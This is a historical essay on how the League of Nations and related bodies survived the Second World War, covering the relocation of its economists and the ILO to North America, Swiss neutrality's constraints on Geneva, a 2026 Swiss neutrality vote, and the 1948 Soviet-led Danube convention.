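Internal rules and personal refusals stopped Avenol. The rule that the treasurer had to sign protected the money, and Lester's and Aghnides's refusals left Avenol without a pliable successor. Hambro was slower to see the problem. He was unaware of what was happening in Geneva, and when he first heard that Avenol meant to resign, he urged him to stay.

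The British government also intervened, telling Jacklin through its consulate that it relied on him to "preserve financial orthodoxy". Lester told the consul about Avenol's plans. The League's officials were using one government's help to defend the League's independence from another. Britain was a paying member with good reason to worry, but its involvement gave some substance to Avenol's complaint about British influence.

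The Assembly could have reduced the risk in 1938 by letting the Commission's chairman summon it without the Secretary-General and by naming in advance who would take over if the Secretary-General resigned. Either change would have shortened the confusion of August 1940, though it would not have brought back the lost contributions.

### How the League survived until 1947

Lester became acting Secretary-General with the written consent of the Supervisory Commission, since the Assembly and Council could not elect anyone. He then needed a budget for 1941. Without one, the League would still have existed in law, because its members had not dissolved it, but it would have had no authority to pay anyone to keep it running.

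Even a meeting of the Commission was difficult to arrange. The Swiss did not want it in Geneva, so Lester obtained permission from Portugal to hold it in Lisbon. Finland forbade its member, Harri Holma, to attend because it feared a hostile press campaign in Germany and Italy. The British replied that Commission members served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and the Finns eventually gave way. The French member could not come because Vichy had appointed him to the armistice commission that dealt with Germany.

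Lester set out for Lisbon by bus in September with a small delegation, but Spanish border officials turned them back. The pro-German interior minister had overruled the foreign ministry and ordered that no League official be allowed to enter. Lester gave the budget papers to some Norwegian diplomats who were crossing the border and returned to Geneva, where he reached the Commission by telephone. His approval was essential because the emergency powers required the Secretary-General and the Commission to agree. The members in Lisbon accepted a duty to preserve the League as long as its member states continued to support it.

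The Secretariat received 3.7 million Swiss francs for 1941, compared with just over 12 million in 1939. The International Labour Organization, which had a separate budget, received just over 3 million, a cut of 60 per cent. The League had already been losing income before the war as members withdrew, and now it also had to collect from governments that had fled their countries. Jacklin moved to London in 1941, partly to press the governments in exile and the British Dominions for their contributions. These payments also mattered politically, because the Commission had tied the League's survival to its members' support.

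Some departments moved abroad, but the staff who stayed in Geneva still had work to do, and Edwards rejects the common picture of an empty headquarters. The political, minorities and disarmament sections almost disappeared, and a single official handled enquiries about intellectual cooperation and past work on mandates (territories that members governed under League supervision). The health section stopped its monthly and annual reports on epidemics but kept its weekly bulletin, and it received 84 requests for information from governments between November 1939 and January 1941. The library continued to collect official statistics from both sides, including German publications obtained through the consulate in Geneva.

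By 1943 it was becoming clear that the Allies would replace the League rather than revive it. The Assembly met for the last time from 8 to 18 April 1946, when the League still had 35 members, and declared the League closed from the next day except for liquidation. It appointed a nine-member Board of Liquidation, which met 42 times. Most of the officials in the technical departments became UN employees, many at the same desks. The UN also agreed to take over the League's remaining fixed assets, chiefly the Palais des Nations, for more than 46 million Swiss francs.

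The Board dissolved itself on 23 July 1947 and Lester went home to Ireland in August. Three officials stayed to have the accounts audited and distribute the remaining money, and they finished on 25 October. A tax dispute with the US Treasury was still open, so the League had appointed Percy Watterson, a former League finance official, as its trustee in America. He sent the members a final letter in January 1948, after the case ended.

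## Moving the League's technical work and the International Labour Organization abroad

By the summer of 1940 Axis or Axis-friendly territory surrounded Geneva on three sides, and officials there could no longer rely on the post. Over the following months the League's economists went to Princeton and some of its drug-control officials to Washington. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which belonged to the League system but had its own director and budget, went to Montreal. The United States had never joined the League and owed it no immunities under the Covenant. Canada was a member but was at war with Germany.

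### The economists at Princeton

The Economic and Financial Organization was the League's largest agency. In early May 1940 its director, Alexander Loveday, asked for help from the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre in Princeton. *The League of Nations at IAS*, written by the historian Patricia Clavin and published by the Institute, describes how the Institute's director, Frank Aydelotte, put together an offer with Princeton University and the Rockefeller Foundation. Aydelotte saw that someone outside government had to act first, because the League was unlikely to approach a non-member and the American government was unlikely to approach the League.

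The government refused to issue an invitation of its own. In a telegram that the US State Department later published, Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, told the American consul in Geneva that an invitation would oblige the United States to maintain the services of an organization it did not belong to. He would not accept that obligation without the approval of Congress, which he did not think he could seek at that time. Roosevelt was running for a third term that autumn. According to Clavin, the State Department and the White House privately backed Aydelotte.

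The Southland Times' *League Invited to Go to Princeton* (1940) reported that Avenol was reluctant to move anyone without official American approval, but he eventually accepted the private offer. He agreed to send eight officials, a party of twenty-two including their families.

Loveday and seven colleagues left Geneva on 6 August and travelled through Spain and Portugal, the only way out of Europe. Clavin writes that a bus crash injured three of them, and that they then waited three weeks in Lisbon for places on a ship, sharing a mattress in a public room. She dates their arrival in Princeton to 29 September. But Arthur Sweetser, by then in New York, wrote to Lester on 26 August that Loveday and the first of his staff were already in the United States. The long wait in Lisbon may therefore have happened to a later party.

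The Rockefeller Foundation helped to pay for the move. The Institute made space by giving up its new dining room and asking professors to share offices while their secretaries worked in corridors. The League still had to fund the economists' work from the Secretariat's reduced budget, and Mumby notes that Percy Watterson went with them to represent the League's Treasury. The League had sent some of its employees abroad but kept its headquarters in Geneva. In October 1940 a British minister accurately told Parliament that "a Delegation from the League Secretariat" was working in the United States, according to Hansard (1940).

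### The drug-control bodies in Washington

The Permanent Central Opium Board, made up of eight experts who served independently of their governments, monitored the international movement of narcotics. If a country seemed to be accumulating too much of a drug, the Board asked it for an explanation through the League's Secretary-General. The Board could hardly do this without reliable mail. In 1940 Herbert May, a member of the Board, told the State Department that the League's drug bodies could work better in the United States, away from the restrictions on their mail in Geneva.

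Edwards gives several reasons why the State Department was receptive. The delegation would be small, and its work concerned health. The United States was a party to many of the international drug agreements, and American foundations and scientists had long been interested in the subject. The officials could also work from a "branch office", which did not need Congress's approval. The Board opened one in Washington in early 1941, together with the related Drug Supervisory Body and the Opium Advisory Committee. Its funding was separate from the Secretariat's share of the League budget, so it did not have to compete with the economists for money. The League's Health Organization stayed in Geneva for the time being, but later opened a small American branch too.

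### The International Labour Organization in Montreal

The ILO might have expected an easier welcome in Washington, because the United States had joined it in 1934 and was its most powerful member. Its director, John Winant, was also an American and a former governor of New Hampshire. Lubin, in *John Gilbert Winant*, recalls that the ILO offered him the post of assistant director immediately after the United States joined.

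Winant asked Hull in June 1940 to let part of the ILO's staff move to the United States. Hull sent a short refusal, and Winant tried again on 23 June in a message that the consul, Tittmann, forwarded. Winant called the ILO "an agency of democracy" and assured Hull that under his own direction it had supported, "without deviation", the international policies that Hull advocated. It was extraordinary for the head of an international organization to tell one member's foreign minister this, and it would have helped anyone in Berlin who wanted to call the ILO an American instrument.

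It did not work. Hull replied that he had discussed the matter with the president and meant no criticism of the ILO. But he said the organization needed "an independent and autonomous status", which the State Department could not assure it on American soil unless Congress thoroughly understood the situation.

American membership thus made the move harder, because the State Department found it easier to help a League agency seeking asylum than to receive an organization to which the United States formally belonged. The size of the request probably mattered too. Eight economists needed desks and permission to stay, whereas the ILO wanted a base from which to run a whole organization. Labour policy was also a more sensitive subject than narcotics or statistics.

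Winant set off to make his case in person but changed his plans in London. He contacted Canada's prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, who let him choose among the Canadian universities. Winant chose McGill in Montreal, partly because the ILO could print documents there in both its official languages, English and French. On 19 August he announced a temporary transfer, as the Waikato Times' *League of Nations* (1940) reported from Washington.

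The first group had left Geneva early that month and took more than a month to reach Montreal. McGill University provided the premises, which included its chapel and were rather disappointing, and the ILO had to finance its work from its reduced budget. The office had employed some 450 people of thirty-seven nationalities at its height in the 1930s, but about forty officials made the initial move. The remaining staff stayed in Geneva, returned home as national correspondents or joined branch offices.

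Roosevelt made Winant, the ILO's director, ambassador to Britain in early 1941. Winant's Irish deputy, Edward Phelan, became acting director because the ILO's Governing Body could not easily meet. In June 1940 Phelan had asked governments not to recall ILO officials for national service, arguing that they deserved the exemption from conscription that many civil servants had at home. The request was sensible, but it could not prevent a member government from offering the director another post. Winant believed in both the ILO and the Allied cause, and Edwards contrasts his open departure with Avenol's intrigues. Still, both men put themselves at the service of their own governments during the war while heading international offices.

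### What standing the staff had

Canada made the strongest commitment of the host governments. The ILO's report to its 1941 conference, which Edwards quotes, describes the Canadian government as ready to take all necessary measures to give the office "its full status and independence as an international institution". Canada arguably owed ILO staff diplomatic immunities even before Winant asked for anything, because it had accepted Article 7 of the Covenant as a League member and the ILO was part of the League system.

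The words in the report are a political assurance, however, and do not settle whether the police may search an office in a foreign city, whether a dismissed clerk may sue it or whether its staff must pay income tax. A current Canadian regulation, Justice Canada's *Privileges and Immunities (International Labour Organization) Order*, covers a Canadian branch of the office, but it does not show what the staff at McGill could claim in 1940.

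The League's officials in the United States had much less to rely on. Hull's telegrams imply that the executive branch did not believe it could guarantee an international organization's independence on its own. The State Department evidently treated the officials well, but it could have stopped without breaking a treaty with the League.

Congress did not pass a general law on the subject, the *International Organizations Immunities Act*, until 29 December 1945, more than five years after Loveday's arrival. The act protected organizations against lawsuits and gave their foreign staff customs privileges, among other things. It applied only to organizations in which the United States took part, so the ILO could qualify but the League could not. It also let the president withhold or revoke the privileges. The Senate Finance Committee said the law was needed because of new bodies such as the International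 Monetary Fund, and because the United Nations would probably have its headquarters in the United States.

The League's tax lawsuit with the US Treasury outlasted the League. Mumby's account does not name the tax. The League had kept money in New York and employed people in Princeton and Washington for years, so the dispute could have concerned its investments, its staff's salaries or something else. A review of Mumby's book circulated by *H-Diplo*, a network of diplomatic historians, calls the dispute "futile", which suggests that the League lost or recovered little of value. If the Treasury did keep the money, the League's members suffered the kind of loss that tax exemptions are supposed to prevent.

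### The Permanent Court leaves The Hague

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League's judicial organ, had no chance to arrange its departure from its seat in The Hague before German forces occupied the city in May 1940. It had held its last public sitting in December 1939, and the invasion ended any prospect of normal work.

The Germans evidently let the court's foreign officials leave. By 19 July Lester was writing about the treatment of its staff in Geneva, and in September its president, José Gustavo Guerrero of El Salvador, joined Lester's failed attempt to reach Lisbon. One judge and a few Dutch employees stayed in The Hague. Respect for the court's immunities is a doubtful explanation, since Germany had left the League years earlier. A court without hearings was no threat to an occupier, and letting the foreigners go also removed the people most likely to protest about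 what happened in the building.

Lester noted that the Swiss gave the Permanent Court's staff hospitality and treated them as ordinary diplomats, but did not welcome the court as an institution. Its members therefore had personal protection, but the court had no recognized seat in Switzerland. The American government had made much the same distinction when it accepted League officials but declined to invite the League. This arrangement was tolerable for the economists, who could write a report anywhere with a library. A court, however, needs governments willing to appear before it and a place to hear them. The Permanent Court had neither, and Edwards describes its wartime existence as nominal.

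### What the moves gained

The Princeton group benefited most from leaving. It grew from eleven officials to thirty-five between 1940 and 1945, while the sections in Geneva made do with very little. *International Currency Experience* (1944), one of its best-known studies and largely the work of the Estonian economist Ragnar Nurkse, examined why interwar monetary arrangements had broken down. The League's expert committees could also still meet in some cases, because in December 1939 the Council had extended their members' terms until further notice, according to a list of committees published by the League.

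Clavin, writing for the institute that had housed the group, credits it with helping to establish the United Nations relief agency in 1943, drafting plans for the monetary order agreed at Bretton Woods and advancing the trade talks that led to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947. But the main drafts for Bretton Woods came from the American and British treasuries, so the League's economists are more likely to have influenced them through research and advice. They would probably have had less influence from Geneva, where a letter to Washington had to cross occupied or unfriendly territory.

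The ILO's main gain from the move was continuity. From Montreal it stayed in contact with most of its members, many of which kept reporting on how they were applying its labour conventions. Its staff of forty could not do all the work of the pre-war office, but they could prepare for the peace. In May 1944 the ILO's conference adopted the Declaration of Philadelphia, which members later attached to the organization's constitution. The declaration restated the ILO's aims, beginning with the principle that labour is not a commodity. The League's Secretariat produced nothing comparable during the war, although the ILO had the advantage of members who wanted it to continue afterwards.

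The Washington office had less in its favor, beyond escaping Geneva's postal restrictions. But the move did show that an international organization could transfer a useful part of its work without asking its new host for a headquarters agreement.

### What they cost in independence

League officials in Geneva had lived among neutrals and had to take them into account. Edwards finds that the officials who moved to North America sided more boldly with the Allies, and that this weakened the neutral members' position within the League. The new hosts can't have been the only cause, since Lester stayed in Geneva and still thought the Nazis had to be beaten, and Winant had promised Hull the ILO's loyalty before it moved. But an official who openly favoured the Allies risked much less in Montreal or Princeton than in Geneva, which Germany might invade.

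The economists' hosts preferred to describe the League's work as harmless. When the Institute for Advanced Study (1941) organized a reunion for American participants that April, it referred to the League's "technical and non-political activities". The label made it easier for a non-member to shelter the League, but it became less accurate as the war went on. One advantage of the move, according to Clavin, was that the US government had ready access to the League's expertise while planning the post-war economy. Other governments had no such access. Neutral European governments that still paid their dues were helping to fund the same experts but could not call them in for a meeting.

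The ILO depended on American goodwill even though it had settled in Canada. On 16 December 1943 Hull (1943) invited it to hold its next conference in the United States, suggesting Philadelphia. The invitation went to Phelan through Winant, the American ambassador in London. Three and a half years earlier, Hull had refused to house the ILO because he could not assure its independence without Congress. A conference was much easier to accept, since the delegates would leave when it ended. By then the United States was also at war and planning the peace, and it had more use for an organization that could bring governments, employers and unions together on its territory.

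## What Swiss neutrality asks of organizations based in Switzerland

The League officials who stayed in Geneva depended on a government that was trying to keep out of the war. In 1815 the great powers had declared that Switzerland's neutrality was in the interest of all Europe, and a reputation for neutrality has helped Geneva attract international organizations. Neutrality also gives the Swiss government a reason to watch what those organizations do and say, because a belligerent may hold Switzerland responsible.

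### Law and policy

The law of neutrality imposes a few duties on a neutral state while other states are at war. For land warfare, the main treaty is a Hague Convention of 1907. Its text accompanied the *Message from the Federal Council of Switzerland to the Federal Assembly* (1919), on whether to join the League of Nations. Under the convention, a neutral state must not let belligerents move troops or supply convoys across its territory. If it restricts private arms exports, it must do so equally for both sides. The convention has no rule about what foreign delegates may say at a conference.

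Neutrality policy is whatever else a neutral government does to convince others that it will stay out of their wars. The government chooses this policy and can change it. Most of Switzerland's requests to the League were matters of policy, so League officials could not look up their limits in a treaty.

### The exemption of 1938

League membership was awkward for a neutral state because Article 16 of the Covenant required members to act against an aggressor. In February 1920 the League's Council accepted a compromise under which Switzerland would stay out of military measures but join economic and financial sanctions. Switzerland played a limited part in the sanctions against Italy in 1935.

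By 1938 Germany and Italy had left the League, and Germany had lengthened its Swiss border by annexing Austria. A trade embargo against either neighbour now looked much more dangerous. Swiss officials rejected leaving the League, but in February the foreign ministry dropped a planned report to parliament on Article 16. The ministry feared that a public debate would harm its efforts to change the arrangement, according to a summary by Dodis, the online edition of Swiss diplomatic documents.

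Giuseppe Motta, the foreign minister, took the request to the Council in May. *The League Council*, a press report from Geneva held by Papers Past, reports that he said the existing form of neutrality exposed Switzerland to "all dangers". On 14 May the Council recognized Switzerland's special position and agreed not to ask it to apply any sanctions.

The Soviet and Chinese representatives abstained, for reasons recorded in a New Zealand delegate's report digitized by the National Library of New Zealand. Wellington Koo of China, which wanted the League to act against Japan, said that economic sanctions were obligatory and that only a collective decision could release a member from them. Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked about the other members' obligations, since they still had to respect and preserve Switzerland's territory under Article 10 even though Switzerland no longer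 had to help them through sanctions. The New Zealand delegate sympathized with the Swiss but found the situation as a whole "not satisfactory".

The case for the exemption went beyond Swiss self-interest. Edwards cites J. F. Lalive's 1947 article "International Organisations and Neutrality" for a criticism of the League by contemporaries, that collective security could turn a local war into a universal one. A member that stays out of sanctions helps to limit the war. But the League now had its headquarters in a country that would take no part in its main method of restraining an aggressor. The association of journalists in Geneva also told the New Zealand delegation that it feared for their freedom to report on the League.

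### The Assembly of December 1939

Avenol, the Secretary-General, had originally planned to keep the League inactive in wartime. In the spring of 1939 the Swiss diplomat Pierre Bonna wrote in *Notice du Chef de la Division des Affaires étrangères du Département politique* that Avenol planned this because the League would have both neutrals and belligerents among its members. The Irish government took a similar view after war broke out. *Extract from a memorandum from Francis T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe* (Cremins, 1939) quotes a telegram in which the government said it wanted the next Assembly to stick to routine business because political initiatives would embarrass the neutrals.

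After the Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, Avenol wanted the League to act. He told the American consul, Harold Tittmann, that Finland would not have appealed to the League without his encouragement. According to Edwards, he hoped that expelling the Soviet Union would raise the League's prestige. Eight months earlier he had refused to treat Albania's complaint against Italy as an appeal, because it came from a diplomat in Paris and not from the government or its delegate in Geneva.

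Finland appealed on 3 December. The Council could have handled the matter alone, but Avenol also summoned the Assembly because he thought its decision would carry more moral authority. The Soviet government refused to attend. It claimed it was not at war with Finland, since it recognized only a puppet government it had just set up in a captured Finnish town.

Latin American members pressed hardest for expulsion, and Argentina threatened to leave if the Soviet Union stayed. Finland was more cautious because it would eventually have to make peace with the Soviet Union. The Irish Department of External Affairs (1939) noted that Finland did not want to make its position irreparable, and the Finnish delegate told the Secretariat that his government would not insist on expulsion.

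Meanwhile, the German government worried that speakers would attack Germany too. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the state secretary in its foreign ministry, questioned whether Switzerland should allow discussion on its soil of disputes that did not directly involve it. He warned that if the Assembly became a forum for Allied propaganda, Germany would be entitled to demand that Switzerland put its neutrality in order. Earlier in 1939, according to a dispatch published by Dodis, he had already told the Swiss minister in Berlin that Germany was dissatisfied with Switzerland's attitude to British and French promises of help.

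Motta did not dispute the warning. Avenol had already guaranteed him that nobody would mention the wider European war in the Palais des Nations. Yet Weizsäcker was asking for much more than the law of neutrality required. Few of the disputes that came before the League directly involved Switzerland, so his principle would have ended most of the Assembly's political work in Geneva. Motta could have answered that Switzerland was not responsible for foreign delegates' speeches in the League's own building. But Switzerland depended heavily on trade with Germany, so this answer would have been risky.

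Avenol had no power to silence the delegates, but many wanted to avoid the subject anyway. Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden told him that they would discuss no political question except Finland's appeal. Britain also preferred a narrow agenda, partly because a Czechoslovak delegation might arrive and Britain did not then recognize any Czechoslovak government.

The Assembly opened on 11 December in a hall that looked almost deserted. Papers Past's *Members Asked to Do Duty* describes extraordinary police precautions inside and outside the buildings, which were closed to the public. Forty of the League's 53 members had sent delegates, according to The Dominion's *Another Test for the League* (1939). A committee of thirteen urged the Soviet government to stop fighting and open negotiations, giving it twenty-four hours to reply, and the Soviet government refused the next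 day.

On 13 December the Argentine delegate proposed expelling the Soviet Union. He conceded that the League had lost all coercive force but said it could still make a gesture. The Assembly adopted a resolution the next day. According to the text Tittmann telegraphed to Washington, the Assembly found that the Soviet Union had "by its own action placed itself outside the Covenant" and left the consequences to the Council under Article 16. It also urged members to send Finland material and humanitarian help.

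Switzerland, China, Bulgaria and the three Baltic states abstained, which did not block the resolution as a vote against it would have. Cremins (1939), the Irish delegate, adds in *Extracts from a report from Francis T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe* that the Scandinavian countries abstained only on the parts connected with sanctions. Belgium and the Netherlands accepted the text but declared that technical help from the Secretariat would not amount to collective action.

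The Swiss delegate cited his country's neutrality when he abstained from the vote to expel the Soviet Union. He also said that the League could organize humanitarian aid for Finland from Swiss soil without violating that neutrality. Switzerland avoided taking part in punishing the Soviet Union, but its abstention still helped the expulsion pass.

The Council expelled the Soviet Union that evening with the support of only seven of its fourteen members. The Soviet Union, Peru and Iran were absent, Finland could not vote on its own dispute, and China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained.

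Two speakers ignored Avenol's guarantee. Joseph Paul-Boncour of France told the Council that he could not judge Stalin without denouncing "the first and chief author of the present European upheaval", clearly meaning Hitler. The delegate of the Polish government-in-exile described the suffering of Poles under occupation. As members' representatives, both men had diplomatic immunity under Article 7 of the Covenant, so the Swiss could not have prosecuted them. Still, the League mostly kept its silence, condemning the invasion of Finland but passing over the German and Soviet invasions of Poland three months earlier.

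Avenol followed up the resolution on 28 December with a telegram drawing governments' attention to the appeal for aid. A League official in Stockholm collected lists of what Finland needed, and food, medicine and winter clothing arrived. Britain and France planned to send troops to Finland through Norway and Sweden, largely to gain control of Scandinavian ports and Swedish iron ore. The Allied Supreme War Council concluded that it could publicly invoke the League's resolution to justify bases in the two countries. This gave neutrals a better reason to be wary of the League than anything said in Geneva, because the law of neutrality does forbid a neutral state to let a belligerent's troops cross its territory.

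### What the Swiss government asked after the fall of France

In 1939 the Swiss wanted the League to avoid one subject, but after France's defeat in June 1940 they wanted the whole organization to attract as little notice as possible. On 15 August Bonna told Adolfo Costa du Rels, the Bolivian president of the Council, that the League could stay if it worked "inconspicuously" and avoided political activity. He also said that Switzerland would pay no contribution for 1941, would not recognize newly appointed delegates and could not guarantee that officials and delegates would keep their diplomatic immunity.

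Bonna denied that Germany was applying pressure and said it was indifferent. But Edwards found that earlier that month Bonna had assured the Germans, through the Swiss minister in Berlin, that the League was politically dead and that Switzerland would not pay. The letter shows that he was anxious about German opinion, though not that Germany had demanded these measures. In June 1941 another Swiss official was more open, telling Lester, Avenol's successor, that the foreign ministry had to contend with German and Italian objections to the League's presence.

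The same official told Lester that the government could not reply officially to his letters and would not pay for 1942 either. The government had already ignored his offer of a courtesy visit to Bern, and it let him call discreetly on the foreign minister, Marcel Pilet-Golaz, only in late 1942. After Germany complained, Switzerland withdrew postage stamps that showed League buildings. In October 1940, Swiss cinemas showed a newsreel presented as footage of the last League officials leaving Geneva.

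Switzerland failed to meet a member's financial obligation when it withheld its contribution. Lester pointed out that the League was paying current and former Swiss officials nearly three times Switzerland's annual contribution in salaries and pensions. Other members, including governments-in-exile with far less money, had to cover this. The statement about immunity was less clearly a breach, since declining to guarantee a protection is different from violating it, but it left officials unsure whether they could rely on Article 7.

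Avenol had made the government's task easier by moving the remaining staff into the library wing, where they were less visible. Lester was less accommodating, and in March 1941 he moved into the Secretary-General's official residence, empty since Avenol left, to show that he meant to stay.

The Swiss never told him to leave. Expelling the League would have damaged their reputation, and the British Foreign Office decided to leave them the "odium" of asking. According to a 1942 Swiss report, withdrawing from the League would look like siding with the Axis. The Swiss also kept helping the League in practical ways. Their lorries took its mail to Lisbon, and their ships carried it on to North America.

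### Sanctions on Russia and the vote of 2026

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland largely adopted the European Union's sanctions. Its government defended this by distinguishing military neutrality from foreign policy. As Népszava's *Rossz hírt kapott Orbán Viktor és Vlagyimir Putyin Svájcból* summarizes the argument, an economic response to a breach of international law is not the same as taking part in a war. Switzerland had accepted much the same distinction in 1920 and given it up in 1938. The government's judgement of what was safe and desirable changed across these three decisions, although the Hague Convention did not.

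The Russian government called the sanctions a breach of neutrality. Swiss critics agreed and launched a popular initiative, a proposal to amend the constitution by referendum. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026), the proposal would have made Swiss neutrality "perpetual and armed" and barred cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have banned sanctions on belligerents, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop sanctions evasion. Since Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council, the proposal would in practice have ruled out most sanctions against Russia.

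Christoph Blocher, a former leader of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, was the campaign's best-known backer and spent 2 million francs on it. The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* reports his claim that Russia now saw Switzerland as a party to the conflict, and says Moscow urged the Swiss to vote yes. Supporters also argued that stricter neutrality would preserve the country's credibility as a mediator.

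Voters rejected the initiative on 27 September 2026. News' *Swiss voters overwhelmingly reject initiative to enshrine stricter neutrality rules* (2026) gives the official result as 70.15 per cent against, with a majority against in all 26 cantons and turnout of 47.06 per cent. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland would remain neutral and keep deciding on sanctions case by case. In Gândul's *Rezultate referendum Elveția*, a People's Party member of parliament warned that the party may return to the issue if the government tightens sanctions.

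The initiative was about what the Swiss state may do, but it also matters to the organizations in Geneva. A government that considers Switzerland a party to a war can use that as a reason to refuse meetings there, even if the organization convening them had no say in the sanctions. Blocher's supporters have a point about this risk. But their remedy would have had its own drawback, because a host state that promises stricter neutrality may also be more sensitive to complaints about what the organizations on its territory say.

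### Whether a neutral host protects or restrains

Geneva did shelter the League in one important way, since no belligerent occupied the city. Officials there could also collect information from both sides. Germany and Italy supplied figures on drug control and epidemics, and Germany exchanged its weekly health bulletin for the League's. But neutrality alone cannot explain why the League's building was safe, because Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands were also neutral when Germany invaded them in 1940. The Permanent Court lost the use of its seat in The Hague as a result of the invasion.

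In 1941 Lester told his American colleague Arthur Sweetser that he could not write his report in a broad and free spirit while his headquarters were in Europe. He hoped only to give the impression that the organization was alive and working. His colleagues in Montreal and Princeton did not have to be so careful.

The Swiss government was only partly responsible for the League's silences. In December 1939 several members wanted to keep Germany off the Assembly's agenda for their own reasons, and they might have insisted on this wherever the Assembly met. Swiss influence is easier to see after June 1940, when the government made discretion a condition of letting the League stay.

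How much Swiss neutrality constrains an organization depends on its work. The League's health officials could go on exchanging disease statistics without offending the German government, and being based in a neutral country probably helped them. But the Assembly's job included saying publicly which state had attacked another, and for that the League needed a host that would tolerate the aggressor's complaints.

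## The Soviet remaking of the Danube Commission in 1948

Switzerland restricted the League's work in Geneva without trying to replace the League, but seven communist governments replaced an international organization on the Danube. In August 1948 they signed a treaty at Belgrade that set up a new commission for shipping on the river, with no seats for Britain or France, and recorded that the old regime had ended. The old regime's terms required British and French consent to abolish its main body.

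### The European Commission of the Danube

The Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in 1856, set up the European Commission of the Danube to keep the last stretch of the river before the Black Sea open to ships. Its members were Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire. According to *International Control of the Danube*, a US State Department briefing paper for the 1945 Potsdam conference, the founders meant the commission to be temporary. They expected a permanent commission of riverside states to replace it, but it lasted more than eighty years.

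The European Commission of the Danube had powers that few international organizations have had before or since. According to *The Danube Régime and the Belgrade Conference*, by the international lawyer Josef Kunz (1949), it made rules that bound individuals directly, tried civil and criminal cases, levied charges and flew its own flag. It also replaced the national administration on its part of the river and was fully independent of the local authorities. Most organizations need immunities because a host state governs the territory where they work, but the commission did much of the governing itself. Most of that territory was Romanian, and Romania protested for decades.

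After the First World War, a 1921 convention confirmed these arrangements. The *Convention Instituting the Definitive Statute of the Danube* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1922) let the European Commission keep all its pre-war powers and privileges (the French version says "immunités"). Its members were Britain, France, Italy and Romania. A second, weaker body, the International Commission, covered the river from Ulm in Germany to Brăila in Romania, and included the riverside states as well as Britain, France and Italy. Russia, a founder of the European Commission, had no seat on either.

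Article 7 of the convention was the European Commission's main protection against abolition. It allowed the commission's powers to end only through an agreement "concluded by all the States represented on the Commission".

### What Germany did to the old regime

Germany denounced the river clauses of the peace treaties in November 1936 and left the International Commission, which had to move out of Vienna after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. In August 1938, a protocol agreed at Sinaia finally met Romania's objections by transferring most of the European Commission's authority to Romania, which left the commission with little more than an advisory role.

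On 1 March 1939 the European Commission admitted Germany as an equal member. The 1921 convention required a unanimous decision for this, so Britain and France presumably consented. By the autumn the two countries were at war with Germany and no longer had representatives at the Commission's meetings, which a German now chaired.

In 1940 Germany had both commissions abolished and replaced with a single one for the riverside states and Italy. The Soviet Union had just regained a bank of the Danube by annexing Bessarabia, and it got a seat too after complaining to Germany. So the Soviet government had joined in abolishing the old commissions without British or French consent eight years before the Belgrade conference. The new members met in Bucharest in October 1940 but apparently could not agree on who should control the river's mouth. Germany controlled the whole river from July 1941 until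 1944.

### Ten delegations in Belgrade

Soviet troops replaced German ones along most of the Danube, and the armistices with Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary gave the Soviet authorities control of all shipping there. In December 1946 the American, British, French and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to hold a conference on a new convention. The conference opened in Belgrade on 30 July 1948.

Ten delegations had a vote at the conference. The Soviet Union, Ukraine, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia were on one side, and the United States, Britain and France were on the other. Ukraine was a Soviet republic, so the Soviet Union in effect voted twice. Austria could only observe, and Germany was absent. The Soviet government refused to let the United Nations attend, according to an editorial note in the State Department's published papers.

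Cavendish Cannon, the American ambassador in Belgrade, led the US delegation. His telegrams, published as *The Ambassador in Yugoslavia (Cannon) to the Secretary of State* (1948), record repeated votes of seven to three. The conference voted by that margin to close its committee meetings to the press and against sending the question of the 1921 convention's status to an international tribunal. Even a two-thirds rule would not have helped the Western powers, because seven votes out of ten is more than two-thirds.

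The British delegate, Sir Charles Peake, complained that Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister and former prosecutor at Stalin's show trials, had mistaken him "for a prisoner in the dock" (Otago Daily Times, 1948). Vyshinsky told the conference that whatever was acceptable in the American draft was already in the Soviet one, and that "what is not in Soviet draft cannot be accepted", in the telegraphic wording of Cannon's reply. When Cannon challenged him, Vyshinsky said he might have been mistranslated and had meant only certain articles. But he made no substantive concessions, and Kunz found the final convention practically identical to the Soviet draft.

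Kunz, who got his texts from an American delegate, concludes that there were "no genuine negotiations at all" and blames only the Soviet side. Cannon's secret telegrams show that the Americans did not try very hard to compromise either. They voted to use the Soviet draft as the basis for discussion, which left France alone in opposition, and then offered only eleven amendments. Cannon explained that this was partly to avoid giving the Soviet delegation a chance to make concessions on details. He already assumed that the United States would reject the result.

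On the last day, 18 August, Vyshinsky took the conference through 58 votes in 23 minutes. Time reports that Cannon abstained on the first 57 and voted against the convention as a whole. Kunz counts 57 votes of seven to three over the whole conference. Since the same number appears in both accounts, Kunz may have mistaken the last day's abstentions for votes against. The telegrams do confirm, however, that the main Western proposals lost by seven to three.

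The Danube Commission's *Convention regarding the regime of navigation on the Danube* (1948) differs from the American draft, as Kunz describes it, in these respects:

| | American draft | Convention of 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The seven riverside signatories, Austria, Britain, France and the United States; Germany after a peace treaty | The seven riverside signatories; Austria after a treaty on its status |
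| Decisions | Two-thirds majority | Usually a majority of members present |
| Entry into force | Ratification by all ten participants and Austria | Any six ratifications |
| Later accession | Open to any UN member | No provision |
| Disputes | Settlement under the UN Charter | A conciliation commission |

Under the American draft, the seven communist governments would have needed an eighth vote out of eleven to pass anything, so the Soviet Union could not have relied on its allies alone. Washington had not always wanted a place for itself. In February 1946, the State Department instruction *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)* (1946) said that the United States did not intend to seek permanent membership.

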